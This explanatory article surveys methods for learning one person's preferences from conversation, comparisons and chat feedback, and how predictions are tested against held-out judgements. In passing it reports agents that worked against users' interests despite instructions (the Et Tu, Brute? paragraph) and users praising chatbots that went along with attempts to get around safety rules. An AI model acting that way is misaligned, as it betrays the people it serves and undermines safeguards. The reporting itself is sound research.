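# Learning a person's preferences from free-form conversation and testing the predictions against held-out judgements

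## What is a preference predictor, and how is it tested?

A preference predictor is a model that uses what a person has revealed about their preferences to predict how they will judge something new. Online shops and streaming services have long made such predictions from clicks, purchases and ratings. Since about 2023, researchers have also made them from conversation. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, questions a person in ordinary language. A language model, often the same one, then uses the answers to predict the person's later judgements. Researchers test the predictions by collecting those judgements separately and comparing the two.

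Elicitation, the process of getting people to reveal their preferences, is much older than language models. The preprint *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) traces it through conjoint analysis and active learning. Conjoint analysis is a market research technique that infers what buyers value from their choices among products. Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program picks the data it will learn from. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published the finished study under the same title, and one of its experiments is a good running example.

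### Elicitation, prediction and test

The experiment concerns what people like to read. A chatbot asks a volunteer questions for five minutes, and the volunteer types replies. Some questions are narrow ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), while others ask about hobbies and why the person enjoys them. The conversation is free-form because volunteers can answer however they like, although the instructions tell them not to ask questions back. The specification is everything the person supplies during elicitation. Here it is the transcript, but a written paragraph or a set of labelled examples would also count.

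The predictor then receives the transcript and the website, title and one-paragraph summary of an article that did not come up in the conversation. It returns a probability between 0 and 1 that this reader would want to read the article, and does this for 16 articles. The original study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 for both the questioning and the predicting, so its results come from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

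Finally, the reader marks each of the same 16 articles "yes" or "no". These marks are the held-out labels, judgements that the predictor was not given and that researchers use to test it. Agreement is the general term for how closely the predictions match the labels, which researchers can measure in several ways.

Li and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary reader who likes science, dislikes finance and plays tennis. When asked to describe their tastes in a paragraph, the reader writes about science and finance but forgets tennis. When a chatbot asks about hobbies, the reader mentions it. The test articles include one about a tennis player's serve and another about basketball. The paragraph doesn't help a predictor judge whether the reader would like either article. The transcript helps with both, because the reader told the chatbot that they play tennis and that no other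 sports came to mind.

With only sixteen labels per reader, one wrong prediction changes the accuracy score for that reader by more than six percentage points. One person's score therefore means little, and the evidence comes from averages over many people. The researchers kept the test short so that every participant could label every case. About 30 people tried each way of eliciting reading preferences, and 388 took part across this task and two others, one on when stealing bread is morally acceptable and one on what a valid email address looks like.

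### Why the test cases stay out of the elicitation

Li and colleagues withheld the 16 test articles from both the participants and the models until the elicitation was over. If the chatbot had shown the reader the tennis article during the five minutes and the reader had said yes, a predictor could have scored a point by copying that answer from the transcript. Copying would not test how well it predicts judgements of articles the reader has never discussed, which is what a predictor is for. Withholding the articles also kept the chatbot from spending its five minutes on exactly the topics in the test.

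People may also label cases to stay consistent with what they have just said, which would raise agreement without making the predictor any better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, guarded against this in an experiment on choices between lotteries. Their participants made 13 choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agent. Li and colleagues were less strict. Their participants knew that the final part would show how well a chatbot had learned their tastes, and they could look back at the transcript while labelling. The researchers told them to follow their intuition wherever it clashed with the transcript, but could not check whether they did.

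Held-out cases also vary in how closely they resemble what the elicitation covered. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, most lotteries in the second set were slightly altered versions of those in the first, and two had the same structure with stakes ten times as large. An article on a subject that never came up in a five-minute chat is further from the elicitation. Two studies can therefore both report agreement with held-out labels even though one test was much harder than the other.

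### Fixed comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Most data on human preferences come from fixed comparisons rather than conversations. A fixed comparison is a question with set options, typically "which of these two do you prefer?" According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they are popular mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

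The standard way to turn comparisons into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a score and makes the probability of choosing *a* over *b* depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Under this model, people can choose inconsistently, and they do so most often when the two scores are close.

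*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to an individual reader's taste in news. An article's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the reader cares about it. Suppose the weights are 2 for science, 1 for tennis and −1 for finance. The reader then chooses a science article over a tennis article with probability 0.73, and a tennis article over a finance article with probability 0.88. The elicitation questions are used to find the weights. The test had the same form as these questions, with the reader choosing one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles.

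A program fits scores to data by adjusting them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen item. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 0.88 and about 2.1 if it was 0.12, so confident mistakes affect the scores most.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank articles without showing whether the reader would open any of them, and predicting the yes-or-no labels of the running example would require further information about where "yes" begins. The model also places every item on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who steadily prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Lambert notes that measured preferences are not always as orderly as the theory assumes.

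### From one person's choices to a reward model

Comparisons are important in AI because developers use them to train reward models, which predict human approval and provide the training signal for another model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used people's comparisons of short clips of an agent's behaviour in place of a hand-written reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the method to general-purpose language models. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers fitted one reward model to the pooled results from 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Developers still use the technique, though Lambert describes it as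 one of several stages in training current models.

Scores fitted to pooled choices describe the preferences of a group of annotators rather than those of one person. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard model treats all annotators' choices as the product of one shared mechanism, although annotators differ in values, expertise and attention. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When two of them disagree over the same pair, a single set of scores can only match one contractor's preference or fall between the two.

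"Held-out" also means something different for a reward model than for a personal predictor. The InstructGPT researchers tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and used separate labellers to check whether the results carried over to new people. A personal predictor is tested on new cases from the same person. A reward model could do well on average with new labellers and still predict an individual labeller's judgements poorly.

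### Four ways to specify a preference

Li and colleagues sort elicitation methods along two lines. A method is passive if the person supplies the specification unprompted by follow-ups, and interactive if the queries can change in response to earlier answers. It is example-based if the person labels cases, and free-form if the person can say anything. Applied to the reader of news articles, this gives four cells:

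| | Examples | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Supervised learning: the reader labels articles drawn at random from a large collection | Prompting: the reader writes a paragraph about their tastes |
| **Interactive** | Active learning: a program picks from a fixed pool the article whose label should be most informative, then picks again | Generative active task elicitation: a language model writes each new question in light of the answers so far |

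Li and colleagues found the bottom right cell empty and filled it with GATE, which covers several styles of questioning. The boundaries between cells are not sharp. In one style of GATE, the model invents articles for the reader to judge, which is close to labelling examples, except that the reader can add as much explanation as they like. The active learning method that the researchers ran sorted real articles into 15 clusters and took one from each in turn, so the choice of articles hardly depended on the reader's answers.

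Still, the grid helps place other studies. The comparisons used to train reward models belong at the top left. Ellis and Huang compared the two cells of the top row, giving one AI agent a person's past choices and another the same person's written instructions. Handa and colleagues' method is interactive, but it belongs in the left column because the person answers by picking one of two options.

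### Effort against accuracy

A person could specify their tastes very well by labelling ten thousand articles, and nobody would do it. Li and colleagues therefore define a good method by two quantities together. Write *f* for the person's own judgements, *s* for the specification and *f̂(s)* for the predictor built from it. The aim is to find the way of asking, *E*, that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E(H_f)}\big[\alpha\,C(s)+\beta\,A(f,\hat f(s))\big]$$

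*C* is the effort required of the person, for instance the number of words typed. *A* is the distance between the person's judgements and the predictor's, averaged over cases, so lower is better. If the reader says yes to the tennis article and the predictor gave it 0.8, the distance is 0.2. If the reader says no to basketball and the predictor gave it 0.3, the distance is 0.3, and the average over the two is 0.25. The symbols in front of the brackets denote an average of the whole sum over the people who might use the system and the specifications they might produce.

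The weights *α* and *β* set how much typing a given reduction in distance is worth. Suppose a written paragraph takes 60 words and leaves a distance of 0.35, while an interview takes 160 words and leaves 0.30. The interview takes 100 more words to reduce the distance by a further 0.05, so it is better only if *β* is more than 2,000 times *α*. The right ratio can't be derived mathematically, because it depends on how the predictions are used. A ratio of 2,000 might be far too high for a news feed and far too low for an agent that spends the person's money.

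In practice the researchers fixed the time at five minutes for every method and compared how well the predictors did, without choosing weights or optimising the formula. This is a fair way to rank the methods at five minutes, but it doesn't show which would do best at one minute or at thirty. Methods that take the same time can also differ in effort, since writing a careful paragraph is harder than answering yes or no, so the researchers also asked participants how mentally demanding they had found the task. Because the formula averages over people, a method can rank first while working badly for some of them.

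### Why this matters for alignment

AI alignment is commonly understood as making AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026). A system that acts on one person's behalf therefore needs a usable account of what that person wants, but it never observes their preferences directly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) lists the information it has instead as prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and any available demographic details. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought to mention it.

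AI agents already trade for people on the basis of this little information. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then negotiated for them in an office marketplace and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve a purchase. Most participants were pleased, but one ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which matched his taste very closely without meeting a need.

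People's satisfaction with an agent is weak evidence of how well it performs. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some people a less capable model. They got measurably worse prices, yet rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. In the lottery experiment, participants chose one of two agents to make decisions for them, and they picked the one that predicted them better no more reliably than chance. Held-out labels provide a check that does not depend on people's impressions of their agent. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents for household energy decisions, suggests limiting agents to actions where good alignment can be demonstrated, which requires a test of this kind.

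The test covers the account of the person's preferences, but an agent also has to act on that account. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports evaluations in which agents with access to a user's inbox and profile ranked options such as flights. In these evaluations, an agent could work against the user's interests despite instructions to serve them.

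## What does a conversation record that a fixed comparison does not?

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If a predictor gives probability *p* to one of the options beforehand, the average information in the choice is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A choice between two options conveys one bit of information on average when the person is equally likely to pick either, but only about 0.53 bits when one option has an 88% chance of being picked, because the choice is then usually the expected one. An answer in the person's own words can convey more than one bit. For example, "I never read finance" rules out every finance story on a news site, although it is less clear about which stories count as finance.

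### "I never read finance"

Suppose a reader makes that remark to a chatbot. In a separate session, the reader chooses an article about black holes over one about bond yields. Each answer decides some later cases and leaves others open:

| Later case | After "I never read finance" | After choosing black holes over bond yields |
|---|---|---|
| A story about share prices | No | Probably loses to a science story, but the reader might still open it |
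| A story about black holes | Open | Probably beats a finance story, but might not be worth opening |
| Tennis or chess? | Open | Open |
| A rocket company sells shares to the public | Open | Open |

The rocket story is about both finance and space travel. The reader's "never" could be a strict rule against finance stories, or the reader could have been thinking only of market reports. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* includes a paragraph from its imaginary reader, who particularly enjoys outer space and particularly dislikes news of whether the stock market is going up or down. That paragraph favours the looser reading but doesn't settle it, whereas a chatbot could ask the reader which one they meant.

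With the earlier weights of 2 for science and −1 for finance, a model fitted to comparisons scores the rocket story at 1 and gives it a 0.88 probability of being chosen over an ordinary finance story, which scores −1. One choice isn't enough to estimate those weights, so the reader would have to make many, preferably including some between mixed stories. Even many choices against finance might not reveal a strict rule against it, because a reader who mildly dislikes finance and strongly likes science would make nearly the same choices.

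### Five differences between the two kinds of data

| | Free-form conversation | Fixed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **What one answer covers** | Sometimes a whole class of cases, with unclear edges | The pair shown, and other cases only through a model |
| **Relevant features** | The person can name them | The researcher or a program supplies them |
| **Trade-offs** | People mention them, usually without amounts | Measurable if the pairs set one feature against another |
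| **Comparing people** | Hard, since questions and wording differ | Easier, if everyone sees the same pairs |
| **Model of how answers arise** | Rarely explicit | Explicit, as in Bradley–Terry |

Conjoint experiments show the advantage of knowing the features beforehand. In political science, for example, researchers show people pairs of invented candidates who differ on chosen attributes. The model in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* infers how much weight each person gives to a candidate's political experience and whether they prefer more or less of it. It can do this because the researchers decided which attributes would vary, but it gives no weight to any attribute they left out.

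A prepared list of qualities can omit features that track people's ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of chatbot answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. The survey didn't ask about length, formatting or refusals, but these features tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the seven qualities did. Some participants brought up length themselves in written comments. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this.

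Trade-offs are harder to learn from conversation. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to pick the best of hundreds of flights from a traveller's description. One description specifies a direct flight if possible and an arrival early enough for a good night's sleep, with no airline preference, but doesn't indicate how many dollars a direct flight is worth. In one version of the method, a language model estimates a weight for each numerical attribute and a program finds the flight with the highest weighted sum. The model then revises the weights based on that flight's actual price and times. This version worked best when a human expert's ranking resembled a weighted sum, and could do worse than the alternatives when the ranking did not. Choices can reveal trade-offs, but only if the options make people give something up. If the direct flight is always the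 cheapest, choosing it doesn't show how much extra someone would pay for a direct flight.

People's descriptions of their own priorities are hard to compare. The PRISM participants rated helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average and factuality at 89, and 33 of them gave all seven qualities the same rating. Chen and colleagues had to rescale everyone's answers to find out what each person valued relatively more. Conversations add another difficulty because the chatbot asks each person different questions. One reader may never mention finance because it never came up, while another says they are "not really into it". Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem if everyone judges the same pairs, but large fitted weights may reflect either strong tastes or just consistent answering, since doubling all of a person's weights turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.88.

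The Bradley–Terry formula lets researchers check its predictions against the data and calculate how uncertain the weights are. No comparable standard formula gives the chance that a reader who dislikes finance will mention it in a five-minute interview. A language model can interpret the transcript, but its assumptions about what people leave out are implicit. An explicit model can still be wrong. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* reports that people use different strategies in conjoint experiments, which can affect conclusions about how much an attribute matters to a population.

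### Where talk falls short

People often describe their tastes vaguely. Someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. People also spread what they want over several messages. According to *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), no single message contained most of the distinct content words that the user typed in 48.7% of PRISM conversations and 30.1% of a set of commercial conversations. A predictor given only one message will therefore often miss explicit requests, as well as anything the user left unsaid.

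People often leave something unsaid because they take it for granted, like the traveller who never thinks to rule out a very long layover. Explanations also rely on the listener seeing what the speaker sees. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports an experiment in which players taught others which objects in a game were valuable, either through chat or by playing while the learner watched. When both could see everything, the chat teachers pointed to shared visual features, with messages such as "top left corner is the best". They used very different language when they shared less of the view. Those who taught by playing mostly just played well in both conditions, and demonstration was less affected by the change. A chatbot that has only an article's title and summary is in a similar position to a learner with a limited view if the reader's preference is about the photographs.

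Even a careful speaker may not know what drives their choices, though the evidence suggests people have more insight than psychologists have sometimes claimed. In the studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people reported how much weight they had placed on each attribute, and their reports correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance. These were controlled tasks with known attributes, so people did not have to work out which features mattered in the first place.

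People may also know their preferences but have trouble writing them down usefully. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions for the lottery task in place of the participants, agents that followed its instructions predicted people's choices about as well as agents given those people's past choices. Written instructions can evidently convey the information needed for prediction, but the participants had trouble expressing it.

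### Learning from choices and correcting the inferences

A comparison records which option a person chose but not why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a name near the start of the alphabet. But a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. This is a serious problem when a program represents each option as thousands of numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 4,096, and 20 choices are far too few to estimate how much each one matters.

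They reduced the 4,096 numbers to ten named dimensions. A language model read 100 pairs of options and wrote reasons for choosing each side, then condensed the reasons into themes such as "privacy" and "moral integrity" for moral dilemmas, or "emotional depth" and "humor intensity" for films. The model then compared options on each theme, and a program used the results to score every option. For each theme, regression found the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matched the scores. Ten weights, one for each theme, then represent a person's tastes.

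The researchers tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third only made choices, while the others also saw three inferences about themselves with each one, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Some could keep or remove each inference, and the rest could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

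A program combined the choices and corrections by finding the weights *θ* that minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20}\log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is the Bradley–Terry penalty for improbable choices, and the term with *λ* discourages large weights. The last term pulls the weights towards *θ̄*, an estimate based on the corrections. The value of *μ* sets how much the corrections count, so at *μ* = 0 they have no effect.

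To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly left out one of a person's choices, fitted the model to the others and predicted the missing one. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| What the model used | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and named dimensions | Choices and ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| The same, plus keep-or-remove corrections | Choices and named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
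| The same, plus five-level corrections | Choices and named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gains in the top row are large, but they are measured against random directions, which are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options varied most, which a program can find without knowing what any of them means. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions did, but dilemma choices less well. For films, then, naming the dimensions did little or nothing for accuracy, but it gave people a description they could read and dispute.

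Correcting the description helped in three of the four cases, and the fall of 0.7 points for films could be due to chance. The gains depended on how much weight the program gave the corrections. The figures above use settings that the researchers tuned on other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains fell to 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and to 0.5 or less on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically reliable. Corrections were most useful after the first few choices, when the model had little other information. The held-out choices also came from the session in which people saw the inferences, so some participants may have chosen films to match what they had just affirmed.

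In all four cases, participants preferred the profiles that used their corrections, even in the one case where the corrections did not improve accuracy. The corrections also let people express much less than a conversation would. A person could say that they loved action films, but not that they had already seen a particular one.

### Feedback in ordinary chats

People also reveal preferences without being asked. A user who tells a chatbot to shorten its answer has judged that answer and given a reason. Such comments are a third kind of data, with some of the flexibility of an interview but no interviewer to follow up. They are usually about the answer on the screen, and because users choose when to comment, their silence is hard to interpret.

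Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for user feedback in chats with the models of the time. They found 101 instances in 77 of 223 conversations. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 instances, asked for clarification in 24, and pointed out a mistake in 31, including 18 where they also gave a correction. Only nine instances were positive, which is understandable because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

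Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely with the counting method. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 3.89% for a collection of about a million conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Long conversations contain much more feedback than short ones, and under a broad definition, many follow-up requests count as complaints.

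People do not always agree on whether a message contains feedback. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models of that period did worse. In the 2024 study, the automatic method flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a newer system, first has a model decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict. The model is instructed to exclude sarcasm, hedging, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment.

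Even a clear verdict can be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with attempts to get around their safety rules. Many complaints, such as "wrong", are too short to act on. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users about why they don't say more, and identified problems with shared understanding, checking answers, expressing what was wrong and giving enough detail. The interface they built to help with these problems drew more frequent and more useful feedback than ChatGPT's ordinary interface in a test with 20 people.

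Researchers disagree about whether users' comments help models improve. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from the original request alone. An automatic scorer preferred the version written with the complaint in only 48% of cases, even when the scorer was also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring was flawed. In their tests on real chats, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. But when only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a judging model preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

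Those results also depend on a model's judgement of whether each problem was fixed, and on real chats its judgements agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) for errors the researchers had planted. Feedback helped with these errors too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The planted errors are therefore better evidence that feedback is useful, although the feedback on them was simulated and usually specified exactly what to fix.

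The 2026 study kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which a model judged to be 47.9% of the cases. The feedback it discarded may matter more for predicting one person's preferences. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan, the comment doesn't show that the recipe was bad, but it is very informative about what to cook for this user.

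Some recent methods learn from follow-up messages without sorting them into praise and complaints. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and objects. The same model goes over its answer again with the objection in view. Training then makes each word more or less likely according to

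$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *y<sub>i</sub>* is a word or part of a word in the original answer. If the user's objection lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.6 to 0.06, *A* is about −2.3 and training discourages that word. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model did slightly better on general tests. For example, its score on a test of instruction following rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports better results for individual users from a method that uses their feedback and long-term conversation history. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested adaptation to individuals, but with simulated users whose preferences they had set in advance.

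## How does a model choose its questions and turn the answers into predictions?

In an interview, the system decides what to talk about, unlike when users comment on a chatbot's answers. It has to choose each question, store what the person reveals and apply that to cases the person hasn't discussed. The simplest design leaves all of this to a prompted language model. Other designs add a probability calculation, examples for the person to criticise or a written list of rules.

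### GATE: prompted questions and a transcript

GATE, the method behind the news reader example, uses only prompting to choose questions. Before each question, the model receives a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question it can. The prompts in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* also instruct it to favour breadth over depth, to treat no answer as complete and to keep each question "bite-sized". The model has to interpret "most informative" itself, without listing the possible answers or calculating how much each would change its predictions.

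The researchers wrote three versions of the prompt. With the first, the model invents edge cases, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine", for the reader to accept or reject. With the second, it asks yes-or-no questions, and with the third, open questions. Invented cases are concrete and can raise possibilities the reader had not considered. Open questions cover more ground but can be too broad to answer easily.

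GATE stores only the transcript, which the predictor rereads for each new article. The researchers asked the predictor for probabilities because, in pilot tests with yes-or-no predictions, it tended to give the same answer for the entire test set.

A transcript preserves details that nobody planned to ask about, such as the reader's remark that no sport except tennis came to mind. But it doesn't show how the model uses them. If the model gives the basketball article a probability of 0.3, it may be relying on that remark or on a general guess about people who like science. The model's questions can also depend more on its prior assumptions than on the person's answers. When Handa and colleagues ran the open-question version for comparison, one participant complained that the chatbot kept asking the same question, and another felt that it had its own "agenda".

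### Degrees of free-form

In early trials, people could also chat freely with the GATE model. The researchers dropped this version because the model repeated itself, became incoherent or strayed from the task to follow the person's latest remark. Limiting it to one type of question reduced these problems. Even then the chatbot couldn't respond to follow-up questions, so the instructions ruled them out, and anyone unsure whether an article about chess counted as sport had to guess.

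A conversation can be more or less free-form, because a study can restrict what the model asks, what the person may reply and who can change the subject. All three versions of GATE let people reply at any length, even to a yes-or-no question, but the model always controlled the subject. Other systems phrase a comparison in conversational language but accept only "A" or "B", so the person can't answer in their own words.

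The trouble with unrestricted chat was partly a weakness of a 2023 model, and current models are much better at keeping track of a long conversation. Restrictions also help researchers compare types of question, because each participant spends five minutes on a single type. The comparison would be harder if some participants had spent that time questioning the chatbot.

### OPEN: choosing comparisons by calculation

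Handa and colleagues' method, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), uses GPT-4 to handle the language and a separate statistical model to track the person's preferences.

GPT-4 first lists ten topics that could affect a reader's choices and ranks them by likely importance. The topics in the study included politics, technology, business and finance, and sports and recreation. The statistical model represents a reader's tastes as ten weights, one for each topic, and starts with a probability distribution over them:

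$$\theta_i \sim w_i\cdot\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad w_i = 1.2-0.12\,i$$

The distribution is centred on zero, so OPEN initially treats the reader as equally likely to like or dislike a topic. Its spread is wider for topics that GPT-4 ranked higher, because the reader is more likely to have strong feelings about them. If *i* runs from 0 to 9, the spread for the top topic is ten times the spread for the last.

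Each possible question offers two articles with two topics each, for example science and health against business and sport. Ten topics make 45 pairs, which OPEN can set against each other in 990 ways. It chooses the comparison that should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. If *H*[*θ*] is that uncertainty in bits, the information gained from answer *y* to question *q* is

$$IG(q,y)=H[\theta]-H[\theta\mid y,q]$$

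The program doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers according to their current probabilities. The result is the expected information gain, and OPEN asks the question with the highest value:

$$EIG(q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid q)}\big[IG(q,y)\big],\qquad q^*=\arg\max_q EIG(q)$$

Suppose that there are only two types of reader, science fans and sports fans, and that they are equally common. The uncertainty about a new reader's type is then one bit. The table shows three yes-or-no questions:

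| Science fans answer "yes" | Sports fans answer "yes" | Chance of a science fan after "yes" | Uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In this example, a "no" leaves as much uncertainty as a "yes", so no further averaging is necessary. One "yes" to the question in the top row makes it 90% likely that the reader is a science fan. With questions like the one in the middle row, the reader would have to give six more "yes" answers than "no" answers for that probability to pass 90%.

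All three questions have equally unpredictable answers, because half of all readers say "yes" to each. They differ in whether the answer depends on the reader's tastes or on chance. An equivalent formula makes this explicit:

$$EIG(q)=H[y\mid q]-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H[y\mid q,\theta]\big]$$

The gain is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the reader's tastes. A good question is therefore one that readers with different tastes would answer differently, each with confidence. If every reader would be undecided, the answer is hard to predict but gives no information about the reader.

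After the reader chooses, OPEN updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that it gave to the choice:

$$p(\theta\mid y,q)\propto p(y\mid q,\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Exact calculation is impractical with ten weights, so the program works with a sample of possible weight sets, which Handa and colleagues call personas. Suppose one persona has a weight of 2 for science and −1 for business, and another has these reversed. If the reader picks a science article over a business article, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a probability of 0.95 under the first persona and 0.05 under the second. The first persona now counts about 20 times as much as the second. The program then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted sample and draws new personas from it, which prevents a few personas from dominating the sample.

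GPT-4 puts each chosen comparison into words and invents an example article for each side. It also reads the real articles in the test and scores them on the ten topics. The statistical model, not GPT-4, then predicts the reader's choice by averaging the choice probabilities across the personas and picking the more probable article.

The ten topics stay fixed throughout, which limits what OPEN can learn. OPEN has one weight for all sports and recreation, so an article about a tennis serve and one about basketball get the same credit for being about sport. The tennis player from the running example cannot express a preference between the two through choices, but could do so in one sentence of a GATE transcript.

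### Information gain for open questions

OPEN can calculate information gain easily because each comparison has only two possible answers. An open question has countless answers, and a program can't list them all. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, get around this by having a language model generate a sample of candidate solutions and a sample of questions. The program works out how each candidate would answer each question, then asks the question with the highest score:

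$$EIG(q)\approx-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of candidates that give answer *k*. The best yes-or-no question divides the candidates in half. With 20 candidates, a 10-to-10 split scores one bit, and an 18-to-2 split scores 0.47. A question that divides them into four equal groups scores two bits, so more possible answers can mean more information. The system could even show the person all 20 candidates and ask which is right, but the person would have to read every one.

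Kobalczyk and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as writing code from an ambiguous request, and their formula assumes that each candidate fixes the answer to every question. Preferences don't fully determine answers, since a science fan may still skip a particular science article. *BED-LLM* (2025) allows for uncertain answers and tries to infer a paragraph describing a person's taste in films. In a test with 200 such profiles, its film recommendations were rated higher than those from prompting alone or from a simpler rule based on entropy. However, a language model played the film fans, and each fan's taste was defined by a paragraph from the start.

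### IRDA: criticising examples

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) starts with examples because people may not know how they would apply a value until they see specific cases. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) illustrates the method with a six-by-six grid on which four agents each own an orchard. A blue agent picks apples, and the participant judges whether it treats the others respectfully.

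The system starts with no information about the participant, so it selects a varied set of examples. It collects over a thousand episodes of the agent's behaviour, represents each as numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. The participant sees the episode nearest the centre of each cluster and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent behaved respectfully. This keeps the number of examples small. The apple study used four per participant, and a second study, about dilemmas for self-driving cars, used six.

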